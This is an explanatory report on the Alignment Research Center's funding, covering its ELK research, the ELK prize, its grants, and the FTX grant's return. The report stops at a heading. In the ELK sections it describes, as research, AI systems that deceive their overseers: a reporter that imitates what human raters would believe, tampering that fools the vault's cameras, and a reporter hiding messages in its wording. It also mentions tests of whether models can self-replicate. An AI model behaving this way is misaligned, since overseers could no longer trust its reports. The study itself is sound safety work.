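# How the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work was funded, 2021 to 2026

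## What the Alignment Research Center is and who pays for research like this

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, which concerns how to make future AI systems act in line with human interests. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, founded it in April 2021. ARC depends on donations, and most of the donors identified in public records think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry, and are of interest mainly because the work is so abstract that donors have trouble telling whether it is making progress.

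Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on examples, but this doesn't tell them why the model behaves as it does or what it will do in new situations. ARC's stated goal is "intent alignment", which means training models to be helpful and honest rather than manipulative and deceptive. ARC expects current methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. It concedes that practitioners may adapt in time, but argues that having better methods ready in advance would still lower the risk.

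### Working on AI that does not exist yet

Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers try a technique on an existing model and measure the result. But a technique may work only because today's models are limited. Christiano helped develop one of the standard techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system far more capable than its judges could get high ratings for answers that only look good, and the problem would not show up in the ratings. Experiments on weaker models can imitate that situation but can't reproduce it.

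ARC responded by doing much of the testing on paper. A researcher proposes a training method, and everyone looks for a plausible story in which it eventually fails. If they find one, they reject or repair the method, usually without writing any code. This is similar to worst-case analysis in computer science, where an algorithm has to handle every possible input, including those an opponent would choose. In early 2022, ARC's *ARC is hiring!* described the aim as strategies that would work "regardless of how far we scaled up ML" (machine learning), and however the models worked internally.

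ARC acknowledges that this method lets a few people get through many ideas quickly but may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A counterexample shows that a proposal could fail, but real networks might never behave the way the counterexample describes. For funders, the value of a long list of rejected proposals therefore depends on how realistic the counterexamples are.

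There is also a numerical argument for theory, which *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks at ARC, sets out. Suppose testing shows that a model does something catastrophic on at most one random input in a million. That is not good enough for a system that billions of people will use for years. A developer might want a figure more like 10<sup>-30</sup>, and nobody can run 10<sup>30</sup> tests. But if someone understood the model well enough to show that a catastrophe needs three independent conditions at once, each with a probability below 10<sup>-10</sup>, multiplying those probabilities would give the guarantee without the tests. This works only if the conditions are the right ones and really are independent, so it requires a very good understanding of the model. ARC's present research, on formal explanations of how neural networks behave, is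 an attempt to get that understanding.

### ARC from 2021 to 2026

ARC has had two teams and two directors, and the dates matter for reading its accounts.

- April 2021: Christiano, having left OpenAI, founded ARC. By early 2022 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and was looking for one or two more.
- 2022: Beth Barnes joined from OpenAI and started an evaluations team, ARC Evals. The team tested whether AI models could do dangerous things, above all whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and make more copies of itself. ARC Evals worked with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".
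- December 2023: the evaluations team left to become a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR dates the announcement of the split to 19 September and the new name to 4 December.
- April 2024: Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body that tests advanced models, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records. Jacob Hilton led ARC in the years that followed. MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives his background as a doctorate in set theory and earlier work at OpenAI.
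- August 2026: Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

Since returning, Christiano has continued to advise the government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

ARC remains very small. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer), one person in operations, and a board of Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. Its 2022 hiring notice offered full-time salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. At those rates, five researchers would cost between $750,000 and $2 million a year, before rent, computing and payroll taxes. This estimate is rough, since pay has probably changed, but it suggests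 how far a grant to the theory team might go.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy was the best-known funder of AI safety research for most of this period. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and the couple's money paid for most of them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, and by then it was taking on more donors besides Good Ventures.

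The FTX Foundation was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded mostly by the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In February 2022 it launched the Future Fund, a programme for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund might spend as much as $1 billion within the year. To move quickly, the Future Fund also gave 21 part-time grantmakers their own budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. The foundation shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and ARC was among the organisations that still had money from the foundation.

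The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, a changing group of assessors evaluates them, and donors decide what to pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each assessor estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each assessor. In the 2026 round, Moskovitz appears alongside Tallinn as a funder of many of the grants, so SFF and Coefficient Giving are no longer wholly separate sources of funding.

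The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller funder and one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations from the public. A small group of grantmakers distributes the money. Most grants are modest and go to individuals or small projects.

### Grants without a specified result

Much of the money in this field is general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work and for which the funder asks for no particular result. The alternative is a project grant, which pays for a defined piece of work and often sets milestones.

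Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* is a typical grant record. It lists the amount, $1.25 million over two years, and the purpose, "For general support." One sentence describes ARC's research as aiming at techniques that developers could use in existing systems and that would scale to future ones. The record contains no milestones and no assessment of what ARC had achieved so far, so readers can't check the later work against it. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have written such an assessment for internal use.

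General support suits theoretical research because researchers can't predict when ideas will come, and they should be able to change a failing approach without asking permission. ARC's theory team did change course, moving from its first problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows, to the problem of explaining neural networks. A grant tied to the first problem would have made that harder. But while ARC housed two teams, it could spend general support on either, so outsiders can't tell from the title of such a grant from 2022 or 2023 whether the money paid for theory.

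### What there was to count

Grantmakers can measure the results of most technical work. An engineering team can show how many people use its tool, and a team that improves a training method can report scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. ARC's evaluations team published findings about named AI models, and has continued to publish evaluations and reviews since becoming an independent organisation, METR. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Testing the newest models needs many people and has obvious customers among governments and companies, so the size of that figure doesn't prove that funders prefer measurable work. But a year of METR's work is much easier to explain to a donor than a year of theoretical research.

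In its first few years, the theory team mainly produced problem statements, definitions and conjectures (precise claims that nobody has yet proved). Such work can be very valuable, and whole branches of mathematics have grown out of a good definition. But people usually recognise a good definition by what it later allows them to prove, and a funder has to decide before then. A false start can look much the same to a funder, because it also produces careful documents and new terminology, and the researchers pursuing it are also likely to find it promising.

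In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor who had followed AI safety research in 2022 recalls that ARC's early work made philosophical sense, but that they struggled to turn it into experiments on existing models. By December 2025, the visitor found the daily problems "astonishingly concrete", with researchers arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

Parts of the programme are still poorly defined. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a researcher on the theory team writes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the word that distinguishes the explanations it wants from mere observation of a model's outputs. ARC has also long hoped to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but according to the essay, nobody has managed to state a mathematically well-defined conjecture about this.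 The essay also describes a result that anyone can check, an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. ARC's work was therefore hardest to judge in the early years, when funders had the least evidence.

### The public records

Three kinds of document show where ARC's money came from. The first is funders' own published grant records. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million, and SFF publishes a table of its recommendations after each round. These records are the best evidence for a particular gift, but they cover only funders who choose to publish. ARC appears in neither SFF's 2025 recommendations nor its 2026 main-round table, but Tallinn or others could still have given to ARC privately.

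ARC's own statements fill some gaps, particularly for the FTX money, since ARC announced what it had received and how it planned to use it. ARC makes such statements when it has a reason to, so they are not regular accounts.

The most complete figures are in Form 990, the annual return that a US charity files with the tax authorities and must make public. It gives total donations, spending, assets, and the pay of directors and the best-paid staff. It is much less useful for identifying donors, because a charity like ARC reports its large donors to the government but may remove their names from the public copy. Many wealthy people also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a host charity, which then makes the gift and is recorded as the donor. SFF keeps one of these accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

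Even combined, these sources don't give a full list of ARC's donors. A reader can take the total donations on a year's Form 990 and subtract the grants that funders or ARC have disclosed, allowing for the possibility that a charity recorded all of a two-year grant in the year it was promised. The remainder came from people or institutions that the public record does not identify.

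## 2021 to early 2022: eliciting latent knowledge, the prize and the first grants

When Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, he was its only researcher, and he thought there was a good chance that the work would bring big improvements in alignment within a few years. ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), that December. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu was ARC's second researcher. The report described one problem and a long series of failed attempts to solve it. The problem, ELK for short, is how to train an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. The knowledge is "latent" because it is in the AI's internal calculations but not in its output.

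### A diamond in a vault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room on camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a neural network that takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the vault took them. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

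The weakness is that people rate only a video of the room. Some sequences of actions produce a reassuring video by putting a screen in front of the camera or swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, and a powerful search could find one of these because it scores well. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool all of them, and that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

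They hoped to solve this by using the information behind the predictor's accurate forecasts. Suppose a screen will make the camera go on showing a diamond, and the predictor forecasts this correctly. Something in its internal calculations must then represent the screen. Developers could attach a second output, the *reporter*, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan, without having to understand how the trick works.

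### Two reporters with the same score

To train a reporter, people need questions whose answers they already know. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough to spot, and label only the cases they are sure about. They would hope that if the reporter learns to answer honestly in easy cases, it will do the same in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that correspond to the diamond and puts them into words. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

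| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, and the training data contain no cases like that one.

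To make the argument more exact, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that lets a reasoner infer the likely values of unseen variables from the observed ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and looks up which of the human's values that point falls under. The human simulator copies over only the video and the actions, then fills in everything else as a human would.

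If *z* is the predictor's internal state and *v* is the video and actions together, then the translator's answer is a function T(*z*) and the simulator's is a function H(*v*). On every training example, T(*z*) = H(*v*) = the human's label. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people sometimes label examples wrongly, the simulator gets a better score than the translator, because H(*v*) reproduces their mistakes and T(*z*) doesn't.

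None of this proves that a real network would learn the simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls it plausible that translation would come more naturally, since the predictor already models the scene. But the paper could not rule out the simulator, and ARC required a training method to work in every case anyone could plausibly describe.

### Why more labels do not help

Ten thousand more examples of the same kind would not help distinguish the two reporters, because people have to be able to judge each example, and the reporters agree wherever people judge correctly. The data would need to include cases where a human observer gets the answer wrong but the label is still right.

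A person can create such cases by operating the vault and trying to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and supplies the label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

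But training could then produce a better human simulator that imitates an observer patient enough to check all hundred flaws. This simulator would get the operator's cases right, because a human can follow any trick that a human can think of. It would still miss an attack that relied on something no human knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under harmless-looking conditions.

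The next suggestion is to have AI assistants do science for the human operators and teach them the results, until the operators understand transistors as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues reply that this might cost far too much. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, could easily cost much less than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that added only a little to the cost of training an AI, so there might always be some things that the predictor had learned and the humans could not learn within that budget. A model that simulated the best-informed humans the budget allowed would fit all the data but fail on exactly those things.

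### Building and breaking

These exchanges follow a fixed pattern, which the authors describe as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning one way that the predictor and the humans might think.
3. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training could produce instead.
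5. The builder may argue that the case is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker only has to show that a case could happen, not that it is likely. But the reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong, and the model has to clearly understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly.

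Since data alone did not seem to be enough, the builder's later strategies depend on how the reporter works internally. One strategy is to train the reporter to minimise its loss plus a penalty C that grows with its complexity. The translator and the simulator have equal losses, so training would favour the simpler one. At first sight that should be the translator, which is like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans understand the world.

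The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity, C(H), stays fixed because it depends only on the human's model. The translator's complexity, C(T), depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the human's. If the predictor models the world as rigid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room may be short. If it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rule gets longer each time. Eventually C(T) exceeds C(H), and the penalty favours the dishonest reporter. The builder can try training a separate reporter for each question, so that each translator needs only a few concepts, but even one concept might take an arbitrarily long rule. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that the physics example is not very realistic, and that the rule can't keep getting longer for ever because the physical world is only finitely complex. It still rejects the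 strategy, since other mismatches between human and machine concepts might have the same effect.

A subtler strategy rewards reporters for relying on what the predictor computes early. The predictor presumably calculates that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show much later, so an honest reporter could stop sooner than one that needs the whole video. The breaker then imagines a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter rewarded for answering early therefore does best by basing its answer on what people will believe.

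### What counted as progress

Christiano and colleagues would have accepted either a strategy that held up on paper and was ready for experiments, or a test case that every strategy failed on and that made them doubt the problem had a solution. Short of either, progress meant finding more counterexamples and learning which strategies came close. They thought, for instance, that penalties on computing time gave the translator a real advantage, though not enough on their own. They had at first suspected that no training score could favour the translator, but by December they no longer saw a clear fundamental obstacle.

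"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also acknowledged that many machine learning researchers distrusted this kind of work, because it lacks good feedback and its link to real risks is tenuous, and it agreed with many of these concerns. Its defence was that the game of proposing strategies and counterexamples provides its own feedback, since a strategy or counterexample that nobody can make precise counts as a failure. This is fair for single moves, because a patient reader can follow the story of the robber and agree that it defeats the strategy.

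The report is much less help in judging how much work remained. The same few people proposed the strategies, refuted them and judged the outcome. They had no formal definition of "knowledge", so they could not prove theorems about it, and no experiment had yet produced quantitative results. Most of the report deals with one part of ELK, "ontology identification", the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones when both reason in a simple, well-understood way. The researchers could not say whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, so even a donor who accepted every argument in the report would not have known how much of the problem would be left after solving that part.

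The closest thing to a milestone in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was an optimistic forecast that by the end of 2022 ARC would be much closer to a solution, or would at least understand clearly what made the problem difficult. That target would be hard to miss, especially with ARC judging its own progress. Christiano gave more informative odds, with perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture. A donor who accepted those odds should have expected no breakthrough in the first year.

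In its December 2021 hiring notice, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also told job applicants that its researchers were "perhaps" 50-50 on whether the goal was achievable. It added that most researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, thought it was not, at least without some philosophical breakthrough.

### The ELK prize

In January 2022 ARC opened the game to everyone with *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It offered $5,000 for any proposed training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published, so that the breaker would need a new one. Proposals did not have to solve ELK. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entries closed on 15 February. ARC also gave $11,000 in prizes to four people who had already suggested strategies.

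ARC warned entrants that better data alone would probably not work, and that they would have to "open up the black box" with a training score that depended on the model's internal structure. It was willing to pay for ideas it already had because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so the prize money went partly toward recruiting and training people.

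ARC first judged the entries that arrived before 14 January. There were 30 proposals from 25 people, and the awards came to $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Jacob Hilton, who would later lead ARC, won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, so the contest can't be credited with finding him. ARC also valued a set of proposals from Holden Karnofsky at $15,000, but he could not receive the money because he sat on ARC's board.

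The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, so most must have been near the minimum, and none came close to $50,000. The contest was still large for its field. An earlier prize for alignment research drew 99 entries over four rounds, and the amounts for each round in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* add up to $60,000.

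The entries fell into families, and ARC published a counterexample to each.

- Several entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while a translator's answer depends on what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator can add variety by picking at random among the explanations a human would find believable. ARC had already published a counterexample of this kind, so the best of these proposals got only honourable mentions.
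- Others proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are useful ones. A dishonest reporter can hide the useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by restricting the wording, and ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in invented details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid full prizes.
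- Another family trains a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first is honest because its predictor is simple, and each later one needs only a small change to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hold a similar hope about AI in general. Its counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second, quite different way of modelling the world. Translating the new part honestly would take a large change, and simulating a human there could take a smaller one.

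The second of these comes closest to showing the method in use, because the entrants' improvements forced ARC to make a less comfortable assumption. It also shows why the results were hard to value. ARC learned that one kind of strategy would fail in a world stranger than any it had previously needed to imagine, but no one could say whether real networks would resemble that world.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers. Most entries explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated "how much convergence there would be". ARC may have already identified most of the obvious approaches, or entrants may have thought alike because they had all just read the same long report and its list of counterexamples. The contest results don't distinguish between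 these explanations. ARC also acknowledged fuzzy judgment calls and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the judging.

In the comments on the announcement of the results, a reader asked how ARC now saw the problem. Xu answered that after about nine months of work they had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at maybe one in three, and believed that ARC was on track for its end-of-year forecast. Another reader thought ARC was wrong to insist on the worst case. This reader argued that training data always fit many possible internal structures, so any solution has to assume something about the structure, and a method that must work for every possible model can't assume anything. Xu said ARC would relax the problem only if it found a fundamental reason why the original was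 impossible, or after a long time without tangible progress.

ARC named no sponsor for the prize, either when it announced the contest or when it published the results.

### The first grants

ARC does not seem to have been short of money in its first year, or at least it didn't ask the public for any. In April 2021 Christiano invited people to register their interest in joining. In December ARC advertised for researchers, without saying who would pay them. A reader asked in a comment where ARC's funding came from, and guessed Open Philanthropy.

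Open Philanthropy's first published grant to ARC, in March 2022, was for $265,000. In its three-sentence public explanation, Open Philanthropy said the money was for general support, described ARC's aims much as in the November 2022 record, and placed the grant within its focus area of risks from advanced AI. It did not mention ELK, though the ELK report had come out three months earlier and the contest had just closed. It also did not give the grant period, its reasons for the grant, the results it expected or the name of the person who investigated it.

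It also doesn't mention that Karnofsky, whose contest entries ARC had valued at $15,000, was both co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and a member of ARC's board. Christiano and colleagues had thanked him especially for his discussions and comments on the ELK report. Open Philanthropy therefore had a leader who had worked through the problem in detail and knew much more about it than most funders know about a theoretical project. He was also far from a disinterested judge of it. Whether he took any part in the decision is not public.

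The grant was small for what ARC was doing. At the salaries in the hiring notice, $265,000 would have paid one researcher for between eight and 21 months. It was also slightly less than the $274,000 that ARC gave away in prizes, which ARC had promised before Open Philanthropy made the grant. ARC may have already known the grant was coming, and since this was general support, it could have spent the money on prizes. But it could hardly have paid for the contest and its staff without substantial money from elsewhere. The public record shows no further money from Open Philanthropy in the next few months. In July 2022, *Alignment Research Center*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, still put Open Philanthropy's total contribution at just over $260,000.

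That month the Long-Term Future Fund made a grant for a retreat where the contest's winners could meet. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the fund's grants over 16 months, lists the grant as $72,000 in its highlights but $54,543 in the detailed entry. The fund may have finally paid a different amount from the one it approved, but the report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

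Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and evaluated this grant, explained that the participants would mostly run the retreat themselves and share what they were working on, and that professional alignment researchers would visit to present their own work. She called the case for funding it "pretty straightforward", because the winners were presumably more likely than most people to be able to contribute to alignment, and retreats of this kind had a strong record of getting people more involved. Her argument depended on people who do well in ARC's contest having a talent for alignment research, not on anyone solving ELK or on ELK being the right problem. A funder could check for that talent a few years later by looking at what the winners went on to do.

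The retreat grant gave ARC a second named funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, but the fund was not very independent of Open Philanthropy. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy, as she disclosed in the report, and it provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

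## November 2022: the FTX grant, its return and the money that replaced it

In 2022 ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, nearly five times Open Philanthropy's grant of that March. Because Bankman-Fried had his own fortune, this was the first large gift on the public record from outside Open Philanthropy's circle of donors. The two funders' staff did have ties, however. Nick Beckstead, who ran the foundation's Future Fund, had come from Open Philanthropy, and in its first public update the FTX Future Fund (2022) thanked Open Philanthropy staff for their help.

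### A grant with few public details

The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) dates the grant only to "earlier in 2022". It doesn't give the month, the purpose, the period covered or the part of the foundation that made the grant.

The Future Fund is the obvious candidate for the source of the grant. By mid-June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. It gave Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, $1.5 million for research on alignment theory, and put $100,000 into a student competition on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC had just made well known. ARC is not among the examples in the fund's June update, or in the first 112 entries of a July copy of its public grant lists. But those lists held only the grants that the fund had chosen to publish, so ARC's absence is weak evidence that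 the fund didn't make the grant.

According to the June figures, the fund's own staff had originated only one AI grant by then, for about $5 million. If ARC's grant came before mid-June and the fund counted it under AI, it must have come through the open call for applications or from one of the fund's part-time grantmakers, who by then numbered more than 100. Otherwise, it came later in the year or from another part of the foundation. The fund usually approved the part-time grantmakers' proposals within 72 hours and checked them mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, so a grant from one of them would reflect one person's opinion of ARC and very little further scrutiny. No assessment of ARC's research by anyone at FTX is public.

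### ARC's reasons for giving the money back

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Some researchers lost money they had been promised, and others tried to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Grantees therefore had to consider that their grants might have come from customers' deposits.

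ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return $1.25 million to them. Because the bankruptcy had barely begun, ARC did not yet know how to do this responsibly, and it would set the money aside until it did. It said it might change its mind if the facts turned out to be very different, for instance if customers and creditors were unexpectedly made whole.

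ARC called the decision particularly straightforward in its own case because it had not spent most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that were less likely to raise more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

Unspent money and willing donors made repayment easier for ARC, but they didn't change whose money it was. A customer whose deposit paid for a grant lost the same amount whether or not the recipient had spent it. ARC seems to have accepted this, since it promised to return the full $1.25 million after spending part of it. Some of the repayment would therefore have to come from other people's donations.

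Others wanted the same standard for everyone. *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, addressed to grantees in the effective altruism movement, accused them of special pleading when they said that they had not known about the fraud, that their grants were small or that the money was only for salaries. The argument is too harsh on individuals. Someone who gave up a job for an FTX grant and did the work would be worse off after repaying it than if they had never applied. The argument is stronger against an organisation that spent the money on things it wanted to do anyway.

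### How a bankruptcy estate recovers gifts

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes an estate, which the court manages for the benefit of the company's creditors. The estate can reclaim some payments the company made before filing, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Debevoise's *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023) includes charitable donations among the payments at risk.

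American law gives an estate two main ways to do this.

- A *preference claim* covers payments in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX means from about the middle of August 2022. The rule exists to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. Grantees were not obviously creditors, and they heard conflicting views on whether such a claim could succeed against them.
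- A *fraudulent transfer claim* reaches back two years, to November 2020. The estate has to show that the company meant to put the money beyond its creditors' reach, or that it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. "Fraudulent" describes what the payer did, so an innocent recipient can still lose. Gifts are especially exposed to the insolvency test, because the donor gets nothing back that could be used to pay its debts.

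ARC received its grant in 2022, so all of it fell within the two-year period. It may also have fallen within the 90-day period, but ARC has not published the month it received the money.

Grantees had some possible defences. The FTX Foundation was a separate nonprofit and did not file for bankruptcy with the rest of the group. But a bankruptcy estate can pursue money that the first recipient passed on to others, unless they gave value for it in good faith, and it isn't clear what counts as value when a charity just does its usual work. Congress also passed a law in 1998 to protect some donations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, has complained that it covers gifts from individuals but not from companies or foundations. A commenter pointed out in reply that extending it to companies would not have helped FTX's grantees,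 since the protection does not apply where the donor meant to defraud creditors.

The estate had two years from the filing to sue. Fortune (2024) counted 23 lawsuits filed on a single Friday, three days before the deadline, against defendants including the exchange Crypto.com and the political group FWD.US. Recipients who preferred not to wait could return money voluntarily through a process FTX announced on 19 December 2022.

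ARC later added a sentence to its statement saying that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate in 2024, "less legal and administrative expenses". It did not give the month or the final amount, or say whether the estate had demanded the money or signed a settlement. ARC therefore held the money for more than a year without intending to spend it, which matters when reading its balance sheets from that time.

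The deduction from the $1.25 million ARC had promised to return may have been the estate's standard offer rather than a departure from that promise. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on to charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. In May 2024, GiveWell paid $625,000 of its $750,000 half, a deduction of one-sixth. Deducting the same fraction from ARC's grant would take off about $208,000 and leave a payment of roughly $1.04 million. This is only an illustration, because legal costs don't rise in proportion to the size of a grant.

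### Other recipients

Other recipients of FTX money, like ARC, promised repayment and then took a long time over it. The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) had received $1.6 million of a planned $5 million from a foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother. In December 2022 it promised to return the money once it was clear who should get it, and it reached an agreement with the estate 11 months later. Stanford University took until September 2023 to announce that it would return its FTX gifts in full. Pollard and Randles (2023), in *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*, reported the decision just after the estate had sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school. Effective Ventures, which then housed several of the main effective altruism organisations, paid the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount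 it had received from FTX in 2022.

Lightcone, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, where much of ARC's field publishes, fared much worse. It had received about $4 million in FTX grants. By Habryka's account, it had already spent almost all of that when FTX collapsed, mostly on the forums and on shared offices in Berkeley, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. He said he would probably have returned the funds if he had been able to. He tried to raise the money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund repayment.

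Lightcone then followed several lawyers' advice not to answer some of the estate's letters, which Habryka later thought was "kind of a mistake". It offered the estate a large share of its remaining cash and assets, but the estate refused, and on 13 May 2024 the estate sued. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records a fraudulent transfer claim, with Lightcone, its parent charity and the FTX Foundation among the defendants.

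The case settled for $1.7 million. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, that this was about half of what FTX had given, and that legal fees took another 15%. Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF's assessors recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

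Lightcone repaid a smaller share of its grants than ARC did but suffered far more. Some of the difference was luck. Lightcone had been spending its FTX money on offices and websites, while ARC was a small group whose main expense was salaries, so it is not surprising that ARC still had most of its grant in November. Habryka believed that bankruptcy law treats charities unfairly in cases like his. The commenter who had discussed the 1998 law with him was less sympathetic, because the charity had got some charitable work out of the money while FTX's victims had got nothing.

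### Whether FTX's customers were made whole

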